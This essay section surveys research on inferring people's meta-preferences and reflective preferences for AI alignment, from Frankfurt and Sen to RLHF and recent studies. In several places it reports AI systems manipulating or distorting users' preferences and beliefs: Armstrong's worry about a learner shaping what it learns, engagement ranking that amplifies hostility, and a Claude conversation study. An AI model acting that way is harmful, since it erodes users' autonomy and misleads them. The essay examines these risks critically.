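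They argue separately, from psychology and neuroscience, against inferring values from behaviour. In one experiment they describe, researchers showed men two photographs of women's faces, asked which was more attractive, and then used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected. Very few noticed. Those who missed the switch explained why they preferred that face, and one reason they gave was the woman's smile, even when the woman they had actually chosen looked solemn. The experiment is a problem for anyone who hopes to learn people's desires by asking, and at least as much a problem for defenders of meta-preferences as for defenders of revealed preferences. If people invent reasons for choices they never made, their reports of which desires they would like to have may be just as unreliable.

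Muehlhauser and Helm note that people choose inconsistently, for example when someone describes the same options in different words. An earlier method for learning preferences treated such inconsistencies as random errors around a person's true values. Muehlhauser and Helm suggest a more specific explanation. One system in the brain weighs up outcomes, while an older one that needs less computation repeats whatever worked before. Perhaps a person's real preferences lie in the deliberating system, and habit repeatedly overrides it.

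This raises the question of why the deliberating system's valuations should count as the person's own. Muehlhauser and Helm answer that people who understood their own brains would not endorse the other system's valuations. That may well be right about a man who keeps reaching for a light switch he knows is broken. It is much less clear for Huckleberry Finn, who concluded after deliberating that he should hand Jim over. Watson's objection to Frankfurt, that one needs a reason for treating one part of the mind as representing the whole, applies here too.

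### Armstrong's bias term

Armstrong's 2016 forum post *Learning (meta-)preferences* began with a weakness in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a method in which a machine learns a person's goals while working with her. The method assumes that the person knows her own reward function, which scores outcomes by how much she values them, and tries to maximise it. But she may say she wants to finish her tax return and spend the evening doing crosswords instead. The machine could conclude that she really wants to do the crosswords or that she really wants to finish the return. Armstrong found nothing in the method to favour either conclusion.

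Mindermann and Armstrong later showed, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, that no amount of observed behaviour can by itself reveal what someone prefers if nobody knows how rational they are. A chess player who always loses may be trying to win and playing badly, or trying to lose and playing well. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem either.

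In 2016, Armstrong proposed having the machine model meta-preferences directly. His formula for a person's reward function has two terms, one for her revealed preferences and one for bias. Her higher-order preferences alone determine the bias term, so a tendency counts as a bias only if, at some level, she endorses calling it one.

This rule limits what the machine can explain away. People's choices are untidy, and a machine fitting a neat reward function to a smoker's habits might include the position of Venus as a factor in how much he enjoys a cigarette. The smoker would reject this, but he might well agree that stress makes him smoke more than he wants to. Armstrong called influences like stress "unendorsed factors", and gave prejudice and worry as examples. He also listed properties that people would like their decisions to have, such as consistency over time, and admitted that the two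 categories overlap.

The rule also means that a machine cannot correct anyone who has no complaint about himself. Frankfurt's wanton and willing addict have none, so their bias terms are empty and the machine would go by their behaviour. The result is worse for Huckleberry, who regards his failure to betray Jim as a weakness. The machine would treat the best thing he does as a bias, unless it found a still higher preference of his that approved of it.

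Armstrong allowed for corrections of that kind. He wrote that a wish to stop procrastinating is good, but not if it does too much damage to imagination. Suppose an illustrator puts off her work for ten hours a week. Her behaviour suggests that she prefers the delay, but she wishes she didn't procrastinate, and this second-order preference puts all ten hours into the bias term. She spends four of those hours wandering round museums, where she gets many of her ideas, and she doesn't want her effort to stop procrastinating to end these visits. This third-order preference takes the four hours out of the bias term, so the machine should help her stop procrastinating during the other six hours without discouraging the museum visits.

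Armstrong's other example is a polite guest who takes the second-largest slice of cake. Offered a large, a medium and a small slice, she takes the medium one, but if the large slice had already gone, she would take the small one. This breaks a principle many people would accept, that a choice between two options shouldn't depend on a third they aren't going to take. The philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser supposedly broke it when he ordered apple pie over blueberry, then switched to blueberry on hearing that there was also cherry. On reflection, the guest approves of her manners and decides that the principle doesn't apply. Her highest-order preference therefore supports her behaviour over her intermediate preference for following the principle, so in Armstrong's model, giving priority to higher-order preferences need not mean overriding what people actually do.

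But he assumed that meta-preferences take priority and gave no argument for it. He thought it might be better to weigh preferences against meta-preferences, but he couldn't see how the weighting would work, so he let higher orders take precedence for the time being. He also stopped at meta-meta-meta-preferences, partly because a longer series might not converge. These simplifications are reasonable in a rough model, but it would be a mistake to cite the post as an argument for the priority of meta-preferences.

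Armstrong also worried that the machine might manipulate the preferences it was supposed to learn, so he suggested that it use data it could not influence, such as the person's behaviour over the past year. But people rarely state their meta-preferences, so the machine might have to work out what they would have endorsed if asked, and it could then influence the answer by choosing the questions. Because the machine's formal model of a person might have lost something important, he wanted it to extrapolate cautiously and stay close to the meta-preferences that people feel most strongly about.

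Stuart Armstrong's larger research agenda of 2019 kept the top-down order. According to *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*, that agenda starts from "partial preferences", simple judgments that one thing is better than another within some mental picture of a situation. The system sorts them by meta-level and combines them from the top down, revising its procedure after each level. Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) describes the AI doing most of the inferring while people supply the assumptions and the method of synthesis.

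### Objections from forum readers

Readers of Armstrong's posts objected to the weight he gave to meta-preferences. One would have been less concerned if the method were used on someone like the moral philosopher William MacAskill, but thought that many people's meta-preferences were terrible. Armstrong replied that in such cases he would give more weight to the ordinary preferences, and that he was working on the problem of meta-preferences that people hold confidently but in ignorance. This sensible answer gives up the rule that higher-order preferences always override lower-order ones. It also requires a way to tell which meta-preferences are terrible. The terrible ones may pass a test based on the person's own meta-preferences, but if the designers choose the test, the system is no longer simply following the person.

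The same reader doubted that even MacAskill would be an easy case, because he works out his values by doing philosophy, and a machine might have to learn to do philosophy too in order to extract his meta-preferences. Armstrong expected a more modest result, which he considered adequate. His system would probably produce something that MacAskill could see the point of, although MacAskill would find parts of it ad hoc and think that it didn't quite fit together.

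Another reader compared a person to a corporation. An AI serving a corporation could watch what it does, ask through official channels, or study the people inside it. It could also ask how the corporation would like such questions settled, which is roughly what an appeal to meta-preferences does. The reader worried that suitable questions could lead the same person to either of two stable answers. She might want the AI to follow her explicit reasoning, or to follow her heart, including everything she can't put into words. Either answer would agree with the meta-preferences she then expressed. Armstrong said this was almost certainly true, and was why he wanted to preserve all of a person's meta-preferences to some degree.

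That reply is a significant concession. Yudkowsky had also accepted that there could be several endpoints, but here the questioner can choose between them. Giving each answer some weight makes the choice of questions matter less, but the system still needs a rule for dividing the weight, and the woman may have no view about what that rule should be.

A third reader suggested going up another level by showing people that their preferences depended on, say, which philosopher they had met first, and letting them judge that dependence. Someone else doubted that most people have articulated preferences beyond about two levels. When their values clash unexpectedly, as when a believer in free markets confronts global warming, they seem to settle the matter by feeling and social pressure. Another participant replied that one can keep asking "why?" for dozens of layers, and that the reasons multiply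 and sometimes go round in circles.

The regress that Watson raised against Frankfurt also arises when a machine tries to learn a person's meta-preferences. Frankfurt could say that a person who stops reflecting has made up her mind, but a machine that finds no more meta-preferences after two levels may have reached only the point where her answers depend on her mood. If it prompts her to go further, it may help create the preferences it reports.

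### Distance from an ethical ordering

*Preferences and Ethical Principles in Decision Making* (Loreggia, Mattei, Rossi and colleagues, 2018) offers a partial counterpart to Sen's ranking of whole preference orderings. It represents a person's preferences as one ordering of the options and a set of ethical principles as another, then measures the distance between them. The distance depends on how many pairs of options the two orderings rank in opposite ways, with a smaller penalty for pairs that only one of them ranks.

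This is close to Sen's approach, as the example of the woman with the unexpected £1,000 shows. Her most moral ordering, M, put giving away all the money first, giving half second and keeping it last. Her choices, C, reverse one pair of M. Her welfare with sympathy included, A, reverses two pairs, and her welfare without sympathy, B, reverses all three. Sorting the orderings by distance from M therefore gives M, C, A, B, the same moral meta-ranking as in Sen's illustration.

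If a person's ordering is close enough to the ethical one, the procedure lets her have her favourite option. Otherwise, she must go down her own list until she reaches an option sufficiently close to the ethically best one. Someone with ordering B, who would most like to keep everything, might have to settle for giving half. Loreggia and colleagues tested the procedure on computer-generated preferences and found no significant loss, judged by each person's own ordering. This is encouraging, but it can't show whether real people would accept the compromise.

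The device is narrower than a meta-ranking. Sen allowed a morality to rank orderings in any way, or to leave some unranked. Here every ordering is ranked by its distance from M, and every reversed pair counts equally, so "all, keep, half" ties with C, though a morality might well leave that comparison open. The ethical ordering also comes from outside the person. A woman who wishes she didn't want to scroll until one in the morning has a view about her own preferences, but that view would affect this procedure only if someone had already written it into the ethical principles.

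## Uses and evidence since 2020

Armstrong imagined a machine that studied one person at a time, whereas the systems most people now use learned from many people. A recommender system predicts what someone will watch next partly from what millions of others watched. Developers of language models rely on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of answers. A second model learns to predict which answer people will favour, and the developers train the language model to give answers that the second model scores highly.

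*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes the formula behind many of these methods, in which the probability of a choice is proportional to exp(βU). U is the expected utility of the choice, and β measures how reliably the person picks what she values most. Suppose the woman who scrolls until one in the morning does so on nine nights out of ten. With β set to 1, a system using the formula would infer that scrolling is worth about 2.2 units more to her than going to bed, because 2.2 is roughly the natural logarithm of nine-to-one odds. The formula allows only for random mistakes, so the system would treat her one early night as the mistake, and the formula has no term for her wish not to want the videos.

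RLHF does involve asking people questions, but seldom this one. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out, raters usually judge whether an answer is helpful, truthful or harmless, not what they would want for themselves. Developers also pool the judgments of many raters, who are mostly not the people the model will later serve. The resulting data contain a great deal about good answers and almost nothing about which desires a particular user would like to be moved by. (Whether a language model is itself a wanton is a separate question, and nothing in this debate depends on the answer.)

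### Informed preferences and adaptation

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) distinguishes six things an AI system might follow: a person's instructions, her intentions, her revealed preferences, her informed preferences, her interests, and values, meaning what a person or society believes the system morally ought to do. Second-order desires are not on the list. Gabriel cites neither Frankfurt nor Sen's *Rational Fools*, though he uses other works by Sen, including a 1973 article on the difficulty of inferring preferences from behaviour.

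Gabriel has several objections to revealed preferences. They provide little information about what people want in emergencies, which people rarely face. People also choose things that harm them, out of ignorance or addiction, and some want to control how others live. Finally, people adapt to their circumstances. Gabriel quotes Sen's remark, from a book on ethics and economics, that someone who has had a life of misfortune "may be more easily reconciled to deprivations" than a luckier person. Such adaptive preferences may reflect what someone has learned to expect more than what would be good for her.

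Informed preferences deal with some of this, but Gabriel has two doubts about them. A system would have to correct the preferences it observed, and it could not learn how from observation alone. A person who had full information and reasoned well about means could also still pursue almost any end, including a cruel one. Some philosophers reply that reason applies to ends as well, so that a man who devotes his life to counting blades of grass is making a mistake, but they disagree about which ends reason requires. Gabriel therefore prefers principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept as fair. He wants these principles to receive "reflective endorsement", by which he means that people would endorse shared rules for AI, not that a person would endorse one of her own desires.

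Frankfurt's unwilling addict also poses a problem for informed preferences. He may know everything about the drug, reason correctly about it, and still crave it. His informed preference would match his wish not to take the drug only if being "rational" already includes not being ruled by a craving.

Adaptation to circumstances is as much a problem for second-order desires as for first-order ones. A woman from a family that never let girls study may not want a degree, and may not wish she wanted one either.

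Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call informed preferences a partial solution. They work when a person's preferences change because she has learned something, since a system can then try to predict what she would want if she already knew it. But her preferences can also drift, adapt to an oppressive or addictive environment, or change because she takes up an art in order to come to appreciate it. In these cases, her earlier preferences are no less informed than her later ones. A system that served only her present preferences might push the later ones in a bad direction, and one that combined her past, present and future preferences would need some way to weight them.

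Their reference list includes neither Frankfurt's 1971 paper nor *Rational Fools*. On adaptation, they cite Sen's *Commodities and Capabilities* and work by Martha Nussbaum. They also cite two works by Sen from 1970 on comparing and combining the interests of different people. So when they discuss changing preferences, they draw on Sen's criticism of welfare economics but not his meta-rankings.

They propose aligning a system with the norms of its role. For a narrow task such as buying groceries, they accept that learning someone's preferences may be enough. A general assistant should instead meet the standards of a good assistant, which society would have to negotiate. It would admit uncertainty about what the person values and leave hard choices to her. It would recognise that her values can take priority over an immediate request, and let those values change without manipulating them.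 It might also try to talk her out of harming someone in anger, and refuse to do the harm itself.

This is a good description of how a decent helper behaves, and it doesn't require the assistant to find anyone's true self. But the original problem remains, because an assistant that lets values override requests must still decide whether "I wish I didn't scroll" expresses one of the woman's values or only her guilt. The norms of the role would need to include a way to decide this.

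### Sen and Taylor in *Full-Stack Alignment*

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) cites Sen's *Rational Fools* and his 1973 article to argue that revealed preferences are a poor measure of benefit, because a choice may come from a considered value, an addiction or social pressure, and an ordering of choices looks the same in each case. On meta-preferences, it cites later writers instead, including Silva-Leander.

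They argue that meta-preferences and informed preferences "do not resolve the fundamental limitation so much as expose it". Someone has to decide what counts as full information, or which circumstances make a choice unreliable, and a preference ordering does not determine either. Sen would probably agree, since he expected the standard for a meta-ranking to come from outside the preferences themselves. The objection is much stronger against anyone who hopes a second layer of preferences will make such standards unnecessary.

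Edelman and colleagues want "thick models of value", which would record why people value things and how one value bears on another. They draw partly on a later essay by Taylor, whose strong evaluators judge desires by their worth. Their main example is a method published by Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman in 2024, in which a language model interviews people about a difficult case, such as how ChatGPT should advise a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. The model asks what they would pay attention to when choosing the words of the answer, for example whether it is supportive. Asking only which advice they preferred would produce a divided vote, and asking for principles might produce slogans. The method counts such a criterion as a value only if it is more than a means to something else.

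People can then compare values and say that one improves on another. Someone torn between honesty and tact might decide that respect for the listener explains when each should come first. That explanation gives a reason for the ranking. A second-order desire or a meta-ranking need not include one. In the scroller's case, an interviewer might learn that she cares about being rested for her children, and a recommender could do more with that than with only her wish to want fewer videos.

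But the method works by excluding some of what people say. Frankfurt allowed that a person might, for no good reason, want a certain desire to move her, and such a wish would probably not count as a value under this method. Whoever designs the interview has to decide which wishes count. The approach is also, by the paper's own account, still mostly theoretical.

### When the system shapes the reflection

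Both proposals assume that the person's reflection is to some extent her own. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) starts from evidence that people often form preferences as they express them. In an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, people favoured a medical treatment more when they read its survival rate than when they read its death rate, although the two rates were equivalent. The order and wording of survey questions also change the answers. A system that asks someone what she would like to want may therefore help produce that wish.

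Kanwal and Tran divide preferences into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values. The identity layer contains lasting commitments about which motives should guide action. They cite Frankfurt's 1971 paper, but not Sen, for this layer. Frankfurt's account fits it only loosely, because he did not require second-order volitions to last or to form part of an identity. Bratman's policies would be a closer match.

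They also use "meta-preference" in a different sense, to mean a limit on how an AI system may change people, and trace this usage to a 2022 paper by Franklin, Ashton, Gorman and Armstrong. The system's designers set these limits, so they need not match the user's preferences.

In their model, the world, the person's preferences and her beliefs all change over time, partly in response to what the system does and how it presents things. The system tries to improve her well-being subject to five limits. One of these, reflective endorsement, requires that at some final date T she not be too dissatisfied with how things went, judged by her preferences at that date. If a video service has made her love scrolling over the course of a year, she will look back on the year with pleasure, and the service will meet this requirement.

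A second limit, on influence, is meant to catch this. It compares her expected preferences with those she would have had under some baseline, such as minimal intervention. Suppose a scale from 0 to 10 measures how much she wants to be a person who scrolls. Under the baseline she would stay at 2, but the service raises her score by 0.1 each week, so the gap grows from 0.1 after one week to 1.0 after ten. If the designers cap the weekly gap at 1 and the running total of the gaps at 5, the service exceeds the cap on the total in week ten, when it reaches 5.5.

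This works fairly well for a user who starts out content with her habits. For a user who is already addicted, the baseline is continued addiction, and a service that helped her stop could use up its allowance as quickly as one that made her addiction worse. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate for addiction, and that designers must then decide which changes count as improvements.

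They also set a limit on conflict between the layers. They say a system would usually reduce this conflict by bringing its practical goals into line with its deeper commitments. But their formula measures only how much the layers disagree, not which layer changes, so turning Frankfurt's unwilling addict into a willing one would satisfy it just as well as curing him.

Li's research brief from the Technical University of Munich, *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (2026), raises the question of who decides what counts as adequate reflection but does not answer it. The brief refers to Sen on adaptation but cites neither Frankfurt nor *Rational Fools*. It contrasts revealed preferences with "ideal" ones, by which it means informed preferences, whereas some experimenters use "ideal" for something closer to Frankfurt's second-order desires.

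### Does serving reflective preferences help people?

Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues ran the most direct test in *Tailoring Recommendation Algorithms to Ideal Preferences Makes Users Better Off* (2023). They built recommenders based either on what people actually wanted or on what they would ideally want, and compared them in a preregistered experiment with 6,488 people. Recommendations based on ideal preferences got somewhat fewer clicks, but the people who received them felt better off, thought their time was better spent, and were more willing to pay for the service and use it again.

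What someone would ideally want is close to a second-order desire, but it doesn't establish which desire she wants to act on when she picks up her phone at midnight. The benefits are mostly self-reported, and people may speak well of a service because it appeals to their ideals. Still, this is evidence that clicks can be a poor guide to what people are glad to have received.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) found in a preregistered audit of Twitter that the platform's engagement-based ranking amplified angry posts hostile to the other political side, and that users did not prefer the political posts it chose for them. Ranking posts by users' stated preferences reduced the hostility but may also have shown users more posts they already agreed with. A stated preference for one post over another is an object-level preference, so the study compares two ways of measuring such preferences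 and does not test meta-preferences.

Kanwal and Tran cite a randomised study by Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020), in which people who gave up Facebook before the 2018 American elections followed the news less, became less polarised and reported greater well-being. The result supports Sen's point that people's choices don't always serve their welfare, but it doesn't show that the participants had wished to want Facebook less.

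Kirk and colleagues (2024) found that people's preferences in conversations with language models differed from those they had stated in an earlier survey. Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025), in *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment*, use this finding to support aligning AI with explicit principles instead of observed behaviour. They think people are reasonably good at stating rational principles and rather bad at following them. They may be right, but the difference between survey and conversation doesn't show which answer was better. Someone who has tried a model may know more about what she wants from it than she did when she took the survey.

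Evidence from ordinary use is more worrying. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's model Claude for exchanges that risked distorting users' beliefs, giving them value judgments that were not authentically theirs, or leading them to act against their values. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, and were more common when people discussed relationships and other personal matters. Users gave higher ratings to conversations with more of this potential for disempowerment. But ratings were below average when there were signs that a user had already acted against her values or adopted the model's judgments.

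Developers who train a model on immediate approval could therefore be rewarding it for conversations that users later regret. But the researchers used an automated reading to judge what was authentic in each conversation, and did not ask users which desires or values they endorsed. Their standard is closer to Frankfurt's concern with whether a person's will is her own than to Sen's ranking of preferences, though an outside observer applies it. Users who had come to believe something false and acted on it kept rating their conversations highly, so even a later rating would not always reveal the problem.

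Anthropic uses reflection as a standard in the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, which describes how the company wants the model to behave. It writes that acceptable forms of reliance are "those that a person would endorse on reflection". For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, and Claude can simply supply it, but the case is different if she has said she wants to improve her skills. Anthropic names no philosophical source for the standard. It is closer to informed preference than to Frankfurt's second-order volition, which is a desire the person already has, because it concerns what a person *would* endorse.

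Edelman and colleagues object to written principles in general because a phrase such as "be helpful" leaves a model to work out what it means in each case. They describe a student who asks for the answers to a take-home exam. A model could help her pass by giving them, help her learn by refusing, or explain the ideas and let her write the answers herself. "Endorse on reflection" is more specific than "be helpful", but it doesn't say when the reflection should take place. The student might endorse being given the answers when she reflects the next morning, but regret it by her final year. Kanwal and Tran's formula is modestly better in this respect, because a designer who uses it must choose a date.
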